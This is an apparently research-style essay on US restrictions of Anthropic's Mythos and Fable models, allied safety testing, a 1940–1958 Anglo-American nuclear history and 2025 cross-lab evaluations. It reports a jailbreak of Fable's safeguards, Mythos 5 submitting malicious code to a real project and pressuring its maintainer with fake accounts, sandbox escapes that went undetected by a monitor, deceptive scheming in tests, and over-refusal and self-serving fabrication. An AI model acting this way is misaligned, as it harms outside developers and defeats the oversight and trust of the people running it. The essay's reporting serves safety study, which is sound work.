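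Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans, because the US order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, a point that much of the commentary blurred.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit,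 including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the comparison, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

The US government lifted its controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. All of these partners were American, and Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June a second letter ended the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes this letter, under which a licence was "no longer required", even for foreigners in the United States.

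Anthropic had made concessions to get there. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power. It made no comparable promise to any allied institute.

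Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when they regained access to Fable. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to expand access. Before the directive, it had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. From 30 June it no longer needed a licence to do so, but it still waited, perhaps because the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls at any time. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* stresses this power.

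### Mythos 5.1, ENISA and Mythos 5.2

AISI was an exception, as it was testing Mythos 5 in July, when access was otherwise limited to selected American organisations. For the tests, AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards, and in 10 of 122 runs the models took unauthorised actions. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. He refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

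Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. It told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

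On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and by the time it granted it, Mythos 5 was no longer its latest model. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency access to GPT-6 Astra.

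In May, Commission officials said they would use the AI Act to obtain Mythos if necessary once their enforcement powers began in August. Access came about five weeks after those powers took effect, but the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and there is no public sign that the AI Office formally demanded the model.

TNW proposed judging whether the British episode was one decision or a new policy by whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI did get that model, Mythos 5.2, before it came out in November. On 2 December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study of how easily a monitoring system can catch an AI agent that does something it should not. The study attributes its findings to AISI's pre-deployment testing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that AISI tested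 a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

The September episode now looks like an exception. AISI had access to Anthropic's models beforehand and regained it afterwards, in a form unavailable to ordinary customers. The newest model in the study is code-named DERWENT, and AISI has not disclosed its developer, so at least one company is probably still giving AISI unreleased models. But the episode shows that AISI's access depends on developers' permission, since it had no right to Mythos 5.1 and will have no right to any later model that a company withholds.

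### Who decided what

The US government made three decisions about allied access in June 2026. Anthropic made most of the year's other decisions, though it is not known who had the final say on some of them. Press coverage often treated them all as a single American policy.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who took it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Limit Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners | Anthropic | Risk of cyberattacks |
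| April to May | Give AISI access but not the EU | Anthropic | None in public |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | National security, without details |
| 12 June | Suspend both models for all users | Anthropic, to comply | No way to check nationality |
| 26 June | Allow Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | US government | Progress on the risks |
| 30 June | End the export controls | US government | Anthropic's new safeguards and commitments |
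| 1 September | Release Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Anthropic; any US role unknown | None |
| By 10 September | Give ENISA Mythos 5 | Anthropic; any US role unknown | None for the delay |
| Before the November release | Give AISI Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic; any US role unknown | None |

There are three plausible explanations for the September decision, none confirmed by Anthropic or the US government. The first is that the US government asked for it or made its wishes known. Anthropic's announcement supports this a little. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as "co-ordinating with the US government to expand access" to partners at home and abroad. But in the same week, OpenAI gave AISI a model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, so there was no general American ban on British testing.

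Anthropic may also have acted on what it expected the government to want, without being asked. Outsiders could not have distinguished this from following an instruction. Anthropic had strong reason to avoid a second letter because it had lost two weeks of sales of its best model in June and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The July incident suggests a third explanation, which most of the coverage did not mention. Ticong reports that in August Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Its model had just attacked a stranger's software project from inside a British government test, so Anthropic may well have withheld the next version from the same testers until they had rebuilt their test environment. AISI improved its containment and monitoring that autumn, and by November it had Mythos 5.2. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but there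 is no other evidence for it.

### Washington's security argument

The American case for restricting access rests on what the models can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, so a method that completely removed Fable's safeguards would give the public Mythos's abilities. AISI itself found that even the April version could take over a weakly defended network without help, which supports the American case. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, reported that the administration feared misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

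The government also had to act on incomplete information. It learned of a bypass within three days of the launch and couldn't know at first how far it went. Access to a hosted model is easy to restore, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. On this view, a few weeks of inconvenience for allies was justified.

Some suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with security. The company had quarrelled with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models, and in March the department had declared it a supply-chain risk. But the administration seems to have been worried about the technology as well, since OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request.

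The argument is weak because nationality is a poor guide to danger. The directive barred a British government tester but not an American criminal, and a foreign spy with a stolen American account would have passed any check Anthropic could have carried out at short notice. The government probably restricted access by nationality for legal reasons. It already had the power to impose export controls, which apply to foreigners, but Congress had passed no law that let it recall a model from everyone. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is based on technical facts.

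Some Americans defend the restrictions on other grounds. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, whose comments TNW collected, expects more restrictions because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. People who hold that view may see a British-led network of institutes such as NAAIMES, which needs early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He said this before AISI received Mythos 5.2, but he could still be proved right within two years.

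### Europe's dependence on American models

For Europeans, the June order confirmed a warning that some had given in April. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said then that access to the most capable models would become critical and that Europe had no plan for securing it. Two months later, the EU received an offer of access from Anthropic, but a letter from a foreign ministry ended it before the EU could object.

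OpenAI's help protected the EU against a refusal by Anthropic, which was the risk in May, but not against the US government, which could restrict both companies and did so in June. In early July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, also a US model, while it waited for Mythos.

European law is also less useful than the Commission's powers might suggest. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had little power over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put it on the European market. The Act can still cover models that a company uses internally to provide a service in the EU, but this provision is hard to apply from outside the company. A developer that judges its model too dangerous to sell widely may therefore owe European regulators less than one that sells it to everybody. The usual threat of shutting a company out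 of the market also has little force when the company or its government is already withholding the model.

Europe's dependence on the models can be overstated, since it still had some defences during the three-month delay. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament in May that companies were already successfully using weaker, publicly available models to find and repair their own flaws. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". In June, Anthropic suspended the models for American and French users alike, but the Europeans had no influence over when access would resume.

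### What allied testers add

Chatham House makes a different objection to the restrictions, which applies even if only American interests matter. Limiting foreign access also limits access for allied safety institutes, and this "weakens the evidence base and trusted cooperation" that governments would need in a crisis, such as a global financial crash that AI had helped to cause. Keeping the test results within the US government would not protect American banks from such a crash.

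The argument is strongest for AISI because it would be hard to replace. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the September decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Excluding AISI left the outside testing of Mythos 5.1 to a smaller group of American organisations.

AISI could have studied the public version, Fable 5.1, as soon as it went on sale, but the safeguards would have blocked much of what a cyber tester wants to try. Testers can still report problems after release, but by then the public already has the model and it is late to change the safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had previously given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, along with information about its safeguards, and had changed its defences in response to what they found.

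After the July incident, Anthropic ran its own simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. If this is right, it is a large improvement. But the figure comes from the company that sells the model, and Anthropic itself cautioned that the test does not predict real behaviour. Outsiders could have checked the result, but the institute that had discovered the problem did not have the new model before launch.

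The December study shows what AISI can find when it does have access. In one experiment, it had models try to escape a sandbox, an enclosed test environment, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

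That conclusion required tests of many models from more than one company. A single lab could not easily have reached it alone, since labs do not normally give each other unreleased models with the safeguards off. The conclusion is also useful to the American government, which uses these models.

A fair objection is that foreign testing carries its own risks. In AISI's July tests, a model with its safeguards off had access to the open internet and attacked a real project. Each additional tester adds another place where such an accident could happen or secrets could leak. But American companies and evaluators had similar accidents in 2026, and the remedy each time was better containment. The incident therefore supports setting conditions for testers much more than it supports choosing them by nationality.

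Some critics object to the whole arrangement because it is voluntary. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Britain could pass such a law for models sold in Britain, but it would have the same difficulty as the EU with models not sold in its market. It would also have to be willing to go without an American model if the developer refused testing.

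### "Trusted partners" and Pax Silica

At the G7 in June, governments discussed a possible solution, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give only approved countries access to the most advanced AI capabilities. Chatham House mentions attempts to renegotiate such a scheme at the summit, but the governments published no agreed terms. The phrase is confusing because Lutnick used nearly the same words that month for a list of American organisations.

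A scheme for allies would improve on the June directive by distinguishing British testers from Russian intelligence officers and letting companies know in advance whom they could serve. Deciding who draws up the list would be harder. If the United States can add and remove countries as it likes, an ally on the list has little more security of access than it had before. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that all of them apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Countries left off the list would also have a grievance. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries that can defend themselves with the best AI and countries that can't.

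Membership would not necessarily help a safety institute either. A scheme could easily let a country's banks use Mythos after its release but leave companies to decide, as they do now, whether the country's government may examine the next model before release.

The United States has been more willing to work with allies in other parts of the AI industry. In late June, while the export controls were still in force or only just ending, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI, including critical minerals. Axios contrasted Washington's desire to include Europe in this supply alliance with its desire to keep Europe from using the best models.

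The two policies are less contradictory than they look. No country can build advanced chips alone, and the United States needs minerals, machines and factories that its allies have. Each member of a supply-chain pact has something the others lack and can withhold it. With frontier models, the United States has nearly everything valuable. President Trump told Axios in an interview that "we are leading everybody by a lot". In the sharing game, the allies have few findings to offer in exchange, so the United States loses little by keeping its own.

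A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that allied governments would join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from this approach, and building alternatives will take most allies years. In the meantime, skilled testing is the most valuable contribution an ally can make to safety. Britain has this expertise, and the United States has spent very little on it. Such expertise may not be enough for an ally to keep its access. The McMahon Act of 1946 cut British physicists off from nuclear work they had helped to begin.

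## British–American nuclear research, 1940–1958

Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, stopped sharing most nuclear research soon afterwards, and resumed sharing it in 1958. They were close allies throughout. The British government was the first to withhold research, while Britain was ahead, but the American government withheld more overall.

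### Britain's early lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, according to *Crucial?*, Lee's (2022) history of the British contribution to the bomb. Uranium-235, the only form that would work, makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Physicists had assumed that a bomb would take tons of it. Frisch and Peierls's figure was too low, but the amount needed did turn out to be a matter of kilograms.

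The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible, and in July 1941 the committee reported that it was. In its report, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, the committee estimated that a plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. By September, Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed to go ahead. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

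American laboratories were also studying uranium, but with less urgency, and some British scientists worked hard to speed them up. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, flew to the United States in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and made sure that American physicists knew what the committee had found. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, summarised the British findings for President Roosevelt, according to the US government history *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* (OSTI). Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that the two countries might coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly.

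Churchill took two months to reply, and then said only that he and his advisers were considering the matter. Lee counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the Americans. His advisers believed that Britain was ahead and did not need a partner, and at least one of them, Lord Cherwell, also feared having one. Cherwell, the physicist Churchill trusted most, had warned him that whoever owned a separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy", so he would not press the Americans to take up the work.

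Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was calling British research "a dwindling asset", and Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled men even for a pilot plant. The MAUD committee had also underestimated the cost. By December American planners expected a plant with the same daily output to cost $150 million (about £37 million), more than seven times the committee's figure.

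Churchill asked Roosevelt for an equal partnership in June 1942 and left believing he had one. Nobody wrote the agreement down, so, as the International Churchill Society (2013) points out, the Americans who ran the project could be ignorant of it or pretend to be.

### The restriction of January 1943

In late 1942 the American effort turned from research to production, under General Leslie Groves of the US Army. Someone had to decide whether the British would take part in this phase. Bush's advice is in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), a declassified document that he sent to the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff on 15 December. He considered ending all exchange and considered sharing everything, and recommended sharing only what the recipient could use at once. In practice this meant:

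- full exchange on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235 on which both countries were working
- scientific research but no plant designs for plutonium, the other bomb material, and for the heavy water used in some reactors
- nothing on electromagnetic separation, because the British were not working on it
- nothing on the design of the bomb

Bush argued for telling the British less. He reasoned that allies share military secrets to win the war they are fighting, and Britain did not intend to build production plants during this one. His reasoning was consistent but hard on the British, who had no plants partly because, as Bush himself noted, they were relying on the Americans for full-scale production.

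James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague, had made the same case in a letter the day before. He thought excluding the British would make secrecy easier and would not be unfair to them. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds a motive that Conant left out of the letter. Conant and Bush suspected the British wanted to take part to gain a scientific and commercial advantage after the war.

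They had some grounds for this. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* records that Wallace Akers, the technical head of the British project, had come from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's leading chemical company. ICI had helped with the MAUD committee's estimates. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue *MAUD Committee* shows that in 1941 ICI had also worked with the physicist Hans Halban on using nuclear energy. But the Americans were thinking about the post-war world as well. Bush told his superiors that reactors might one day supply millions of kilowatts of power, and that if other nations used them, the United States had to as well.

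The restrictions took effect in January 1943. On 16 February Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the US War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). He sent three more messages by 20 March, and Hopkins promised an answer soon. Churchill met Bush that summer and denied any interest in commerce. The British explained that they wanted their own nuclear weapons after the war. This probably ended the suspicion about ICI, but it is unlikely to have reassured anyone who hoped for an American monopoly.

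### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. According to Lee, Roosevelt restored cooperation in return for Churchill's consent to an American commander for the Normandy landings. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, Atomic Archive), the two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information with them.

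Under the fourth clause, the American president would set the terms on which Britain could enjoy any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, with no possibility of appeal, because the United States was paying most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". In effect, he gave the president control over Britain's future nuclear industry in exchange for readmission to the project. This was a large concession, but it was also the most convincing way to show that he was not acting for ICI.

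The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee could agree on a programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Its members had a right to all information. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project were to exchange findings fully, but information about large plants would be shared only under "ad hoc arrangements".

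Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves used that phrase to control what the British learned about production. James Chadwick, the only British scientist to see the plutonium works at Hanford, made a single visit.

The British did better at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Britain never had more than about 30 people there, but nearly a third of its long-term members led research groups. Groves praised their contributions in August 1945, but called them merely "helpful" in his memoirs 18 years later. Lee judges that the Americans would have succeeded without the British, though perhaps not by August 1945. A small expert ally can probably speed up a richer ally's project, even if the project would succeed without it.

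### The McMahon Act of 1946

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the war, for military and commercial purposes, until both sides decided to end it. Bush, who had not been consulted, wrote in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was much disturbed to find the president negotiating post-war relations without his American advisers. Roosevelt died seven months after the agreement without having told anyone in his government about it.

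His successor, Harry Truman, signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada in November 1945. The two sides soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, gives both positions. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to American help with its plants. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium ore, where they benefited, but much less where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

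The Americans had a legal objection too. Under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, members must register their treaties, so a new agreement would have become public during the UN's talks on international control of atomic energy. The negotiations broke down in the spring of 1946.

Congress was then debating a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to move atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. The first version allowed some international exchange of science. But in February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Brown notes that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

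Truman signed the McMahon Act, officially the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946. It barred officials from passing "restricted data" to any other country, with a maximum penalty of death. The term covered civilian as well as military information, including how to produce the material for bombs. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had used freely. Britain had relied on secret promises between leaders, but Congress did not know of them when it passed the act and made no exception for Britain. Its atomic energy committee did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

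### Uranium and the modus vivendi of 1948

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. By then the Americans needed Britain's uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had each taken half of the new uranium ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no plants to use its half, so it built up stocks while the American programme ran short.

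Bush acknowledged in *British Plutonium Production*, a 1948 memorandum to the secretary of defense, that the Americans had let the relationship "fall into disuse" and reopened talks when their supply of raw material became a problem. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) describe the purpose of the talks as removing misunderstandings and obtaining more ore. American officials also wanted to revise the wartime agreements, especially the British right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

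The result was a modus vivendi, a working arrangement that the committee recorded in its minutes in January 1948 to avoid signing a treaty. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb but was freed from the clause on industrial advantages. The Americans got most of the ore, and British stocks fell to what current work required.

In return the British got technical exchange in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. When the committee discussed possible areas, David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave radiological safety procedures as an example, according to the Office of the Historian. Another area was the design of reactors that put their heat to use. Safety was among the first things the Americans were willing to share again, presumably because sharing it helped Britain without bringing it much closer to a bomb. Arneson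 concedes that the United States shared less in these areas than Britain would have liked.

The arrangement produced little trust. Later in 1948 Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, objected when he learned that Britain was developing weapons and making plutonium. Bush pointed out that the British had already reported their two plutonium reactors in the papers used to divide the ore.

### The Fuchs case

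The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly and weakened the case for secrecy. Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. In February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs. He had worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission and now headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. He confessed to giving the Soviet Union the bomb's secrets.

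Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". Two more cases confirmed American doubts about British security. Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, disappeared to the Soviet Union that October, and Donald Maclean did the same in 1951. Maclean was a diplomat who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington and served in the Combined Policy Committee's secretariat.

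The modus vivendi survived Fuchs's confession, although Brown writes that the confession ended it. Arneson, apparently writing for a summit in 1953, reported that the arrangement was still in force and that exchange continued in all nine areas. But the case ended hope of anything beyond this arrangement. History of Government's *What's the context?* (2020), by a British government historian, similarly describes the case as a shock to atomic cooperation that was already under strain, but says the wider relationship, including work on intelligence, remained solid.

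As Wellerstein observes, Fuchs proved that Conant had been right to worry about secrecy. If Roosevelt had kept the British out in 1943, Fuchs would not have been at Los Alamos. But the case is weaker evidence for the McMahon Act, because Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union the most damaging material when the Act excluded Britain in 1946, and the Soviet Union also had Americans spying for it.

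### British tests, Sputnik and the 1958 agreement

Britain exploded its own atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. This put Britain behind again and disappointed any ministers who had expected the British bomb to restore the partnership. In July 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too.

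American policy began to change. President Eisenhower, elected in 1952, thought the McMahon Act was unfair to allies, though Strauss, by now his atomic adviser, was less generous. In August 1954 Congress amended the Act to allow more cooperation with countries that had made significant advances, and the two governments signed a limited agreement the following year. By 1956 the US Air Force was ready to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, which was getting its first nuclear bombers. The Suez crisis that autumn, when Britain and France attacked Egypt without American support, interrupted these talks for some months.

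The final push came in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans suddenly felt exposed to Soviet missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and proposed that they pool their efforts. British officials also won over Strauss when he passed through London. Before the end of the month Eisenhower had promised to seek closer scientific collaboration.

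In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design. Congress amended the law again the next summer, allowing the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress, and only Britain qualified. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange information on nuclear weapons. An amendment in 1959 widened the exchange of materials.

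### Did exclusion produce the British bomb?

Shortly before the McMahon Act passed, Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would build its own plants if the bill became law. Ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, five months after Truman signed the Act. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin was the most forceful of them. In October 1946 he came to a meeting straight from an unpleasant telephone call with his American counterpart and said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at like that. Britain had to have the bomb, he said, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The following January he argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

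However, the British had wanted a bomb since 1941, and by September 1945, almost a year before the Act, they were planning to produce plutonium. Although the British programme was partly a result of exclusion, it also made the Americans less willing to help. When Britain announced that it would build large reactors, American officials asked whether they should assist a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

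The historian Geoffrey Skinner, whose recent interpretation Lee discusses, doubts that 1946 was a turning point. He thinks the United States had wanted a monopoly ever since a bomb looked feasible, and that the Act gave legal form to a policy that the friendship between Roosevelt and Churchill had softened during the war. This fits Groves's conduct after Quebec, but is harder to square with Los Alamos, where British scientists had seen a great deal before the Act ended their access.

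The evidence best supports the narrower claim that exclusion made the British programme separate. Britain was still asking for full collaboration in 1949, and when Churchill returned to office in 1951 he still thought that it should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to make bombs but not necessarily the bombs. Britain might have accepted a share in joint production if it had been given access. Instead, British engineers spent almost six years working out for themselves how to produce plutonium and make components to unusual precision. Some in Britain came to think that the exclusion had benefited them. It left the Americans with no say over the weapons of a third nuclear power, and Lee reports that they then wanted as much control over the use of those weapons as they could get.

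### Did Britain need something to trade?

The uranium talks are the clearest example of a trade. The Americans returned to negotiations when they ran short of ore, and they got what they wanted in the modus vivendi. At Quebec, Churchill had also traded commercial rights and the Normandy command for access. In the amendments of 1954 and 1958, Congress wrote this principle of exchange into law by allowing the fullest sharing only with a country that had already done much of the work.

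But a successful test was not enough by itself. Britain waited nearly six years after its first test for an agreement, and France, which tested a bomb in 1960, never got a comparable one. The launch of Sputnik had changed what the Americans thought they needed, and Eisenhower promised closer cooperation before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1957, so the hydrogen bomb was not decisive at first. Besides its scientists' knowledge, Britain could offer bombers, sites for American missiles and political support. The Soviet threat explains why the agreement came in 1958, but the scientists' knowledge probably determined how much Britain got from it.

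### How far the likeness to AI holds

The nuclear case most resembles AI in the leading state's motives. The United States doubted that British help was worth the risk to its secrets, suspected Britain of commercial designs, and drew the line by nationality, as it did again in its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models. The ally's position is also similar, since British expertise lost value quickly once the Americans had the industrial plant. The cases differ in who owns the technology. The bomb was a secret state project without customers, so Congress could end most exchange with one law and Britain could not buy back what it had lost. Companies build frontier AI and sell access to it, so allies can normally use models they could not have built, and American companies lose money when their government shuts foreigners out. This access reduces the pressure on allies to build their own models,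 but it does not give their safety institutes the pre-release access they need. An excluded ally would also find it harder than Britain did to catch up alone. British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing that the bomb worked and roughly how to make it, and a 1945 design was still useful in 1952. A frontier model would no longer be in use by the time a country had spent six years matching it.

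## Competing labs that test each other's models and share warnings

American AI developers sell public access to their models, so competitors can test them without asking. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this by agreement, and each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published their findings simultaneously on 27 August, so neither had to expose its rival's faults first and hope for fair treatment in return.

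### The exchange of tests in 2025

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both used an API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. According to OpenAI (2025), each company also relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. The models were all already public, and an API doesn't expose a model's weights or training data, so each company had the same access as a paying customer, but with some safeguards relaxed.

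OpenAI's main results were these:

| OpenAI's test | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores | Perfect score for o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Strong, but weaker when a harmful request was put in the past tense | Strong for o3 and o4-mini, clearly weaker for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Factual questions without web access | Refused as many as 70 percent, so made few false statements | o3 refused far less and gave more right and more wrong answers |
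| Scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 among the worst | o3 among the best, o4-mini among the worst |

Some of these results are less clear than they look. In the jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and had an AI grader mark the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and attributed most of the gap to grading errors. For example, when a landlord asked how to keep certain tenants out without admitting it, Opus 4 declined by explaining fair-housing law, and the grader counted this as a failure. The refusals are also easy to misread. On one set of short factual questions, Claude answered much less often than o3, but its ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same.

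The scheming test used 13 simulated tasks, and OpenAI ran each of them 100 times. In one, the model has to tidy up the code for an evaluation, and its context shows that its research funding depends on the success rate staying below a certain level. The true rate is higher, and the task tests whether the model will plant bugs to lower it. On average the two companies' models performed almost the same, but their written reasoning differed. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words to do with deception even while deceiving. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, so it was valuable for a competitor to notice the difference.

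Anthropic tested the models in long simulated conversations and tasks where they could do something seriously wrong. According to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, a German report on both studies, Anthropic judged none of the models to be conspicuously misaligned. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with harmful requests, including some related to crime and terrorism. The tester often had to repeat the request or offer a flimsy excuse, such as research to prevent harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that o3 came out better aligned than Anthropic's own models. But o3 also refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic recorded cases where it made things up in ways that served its own interests.

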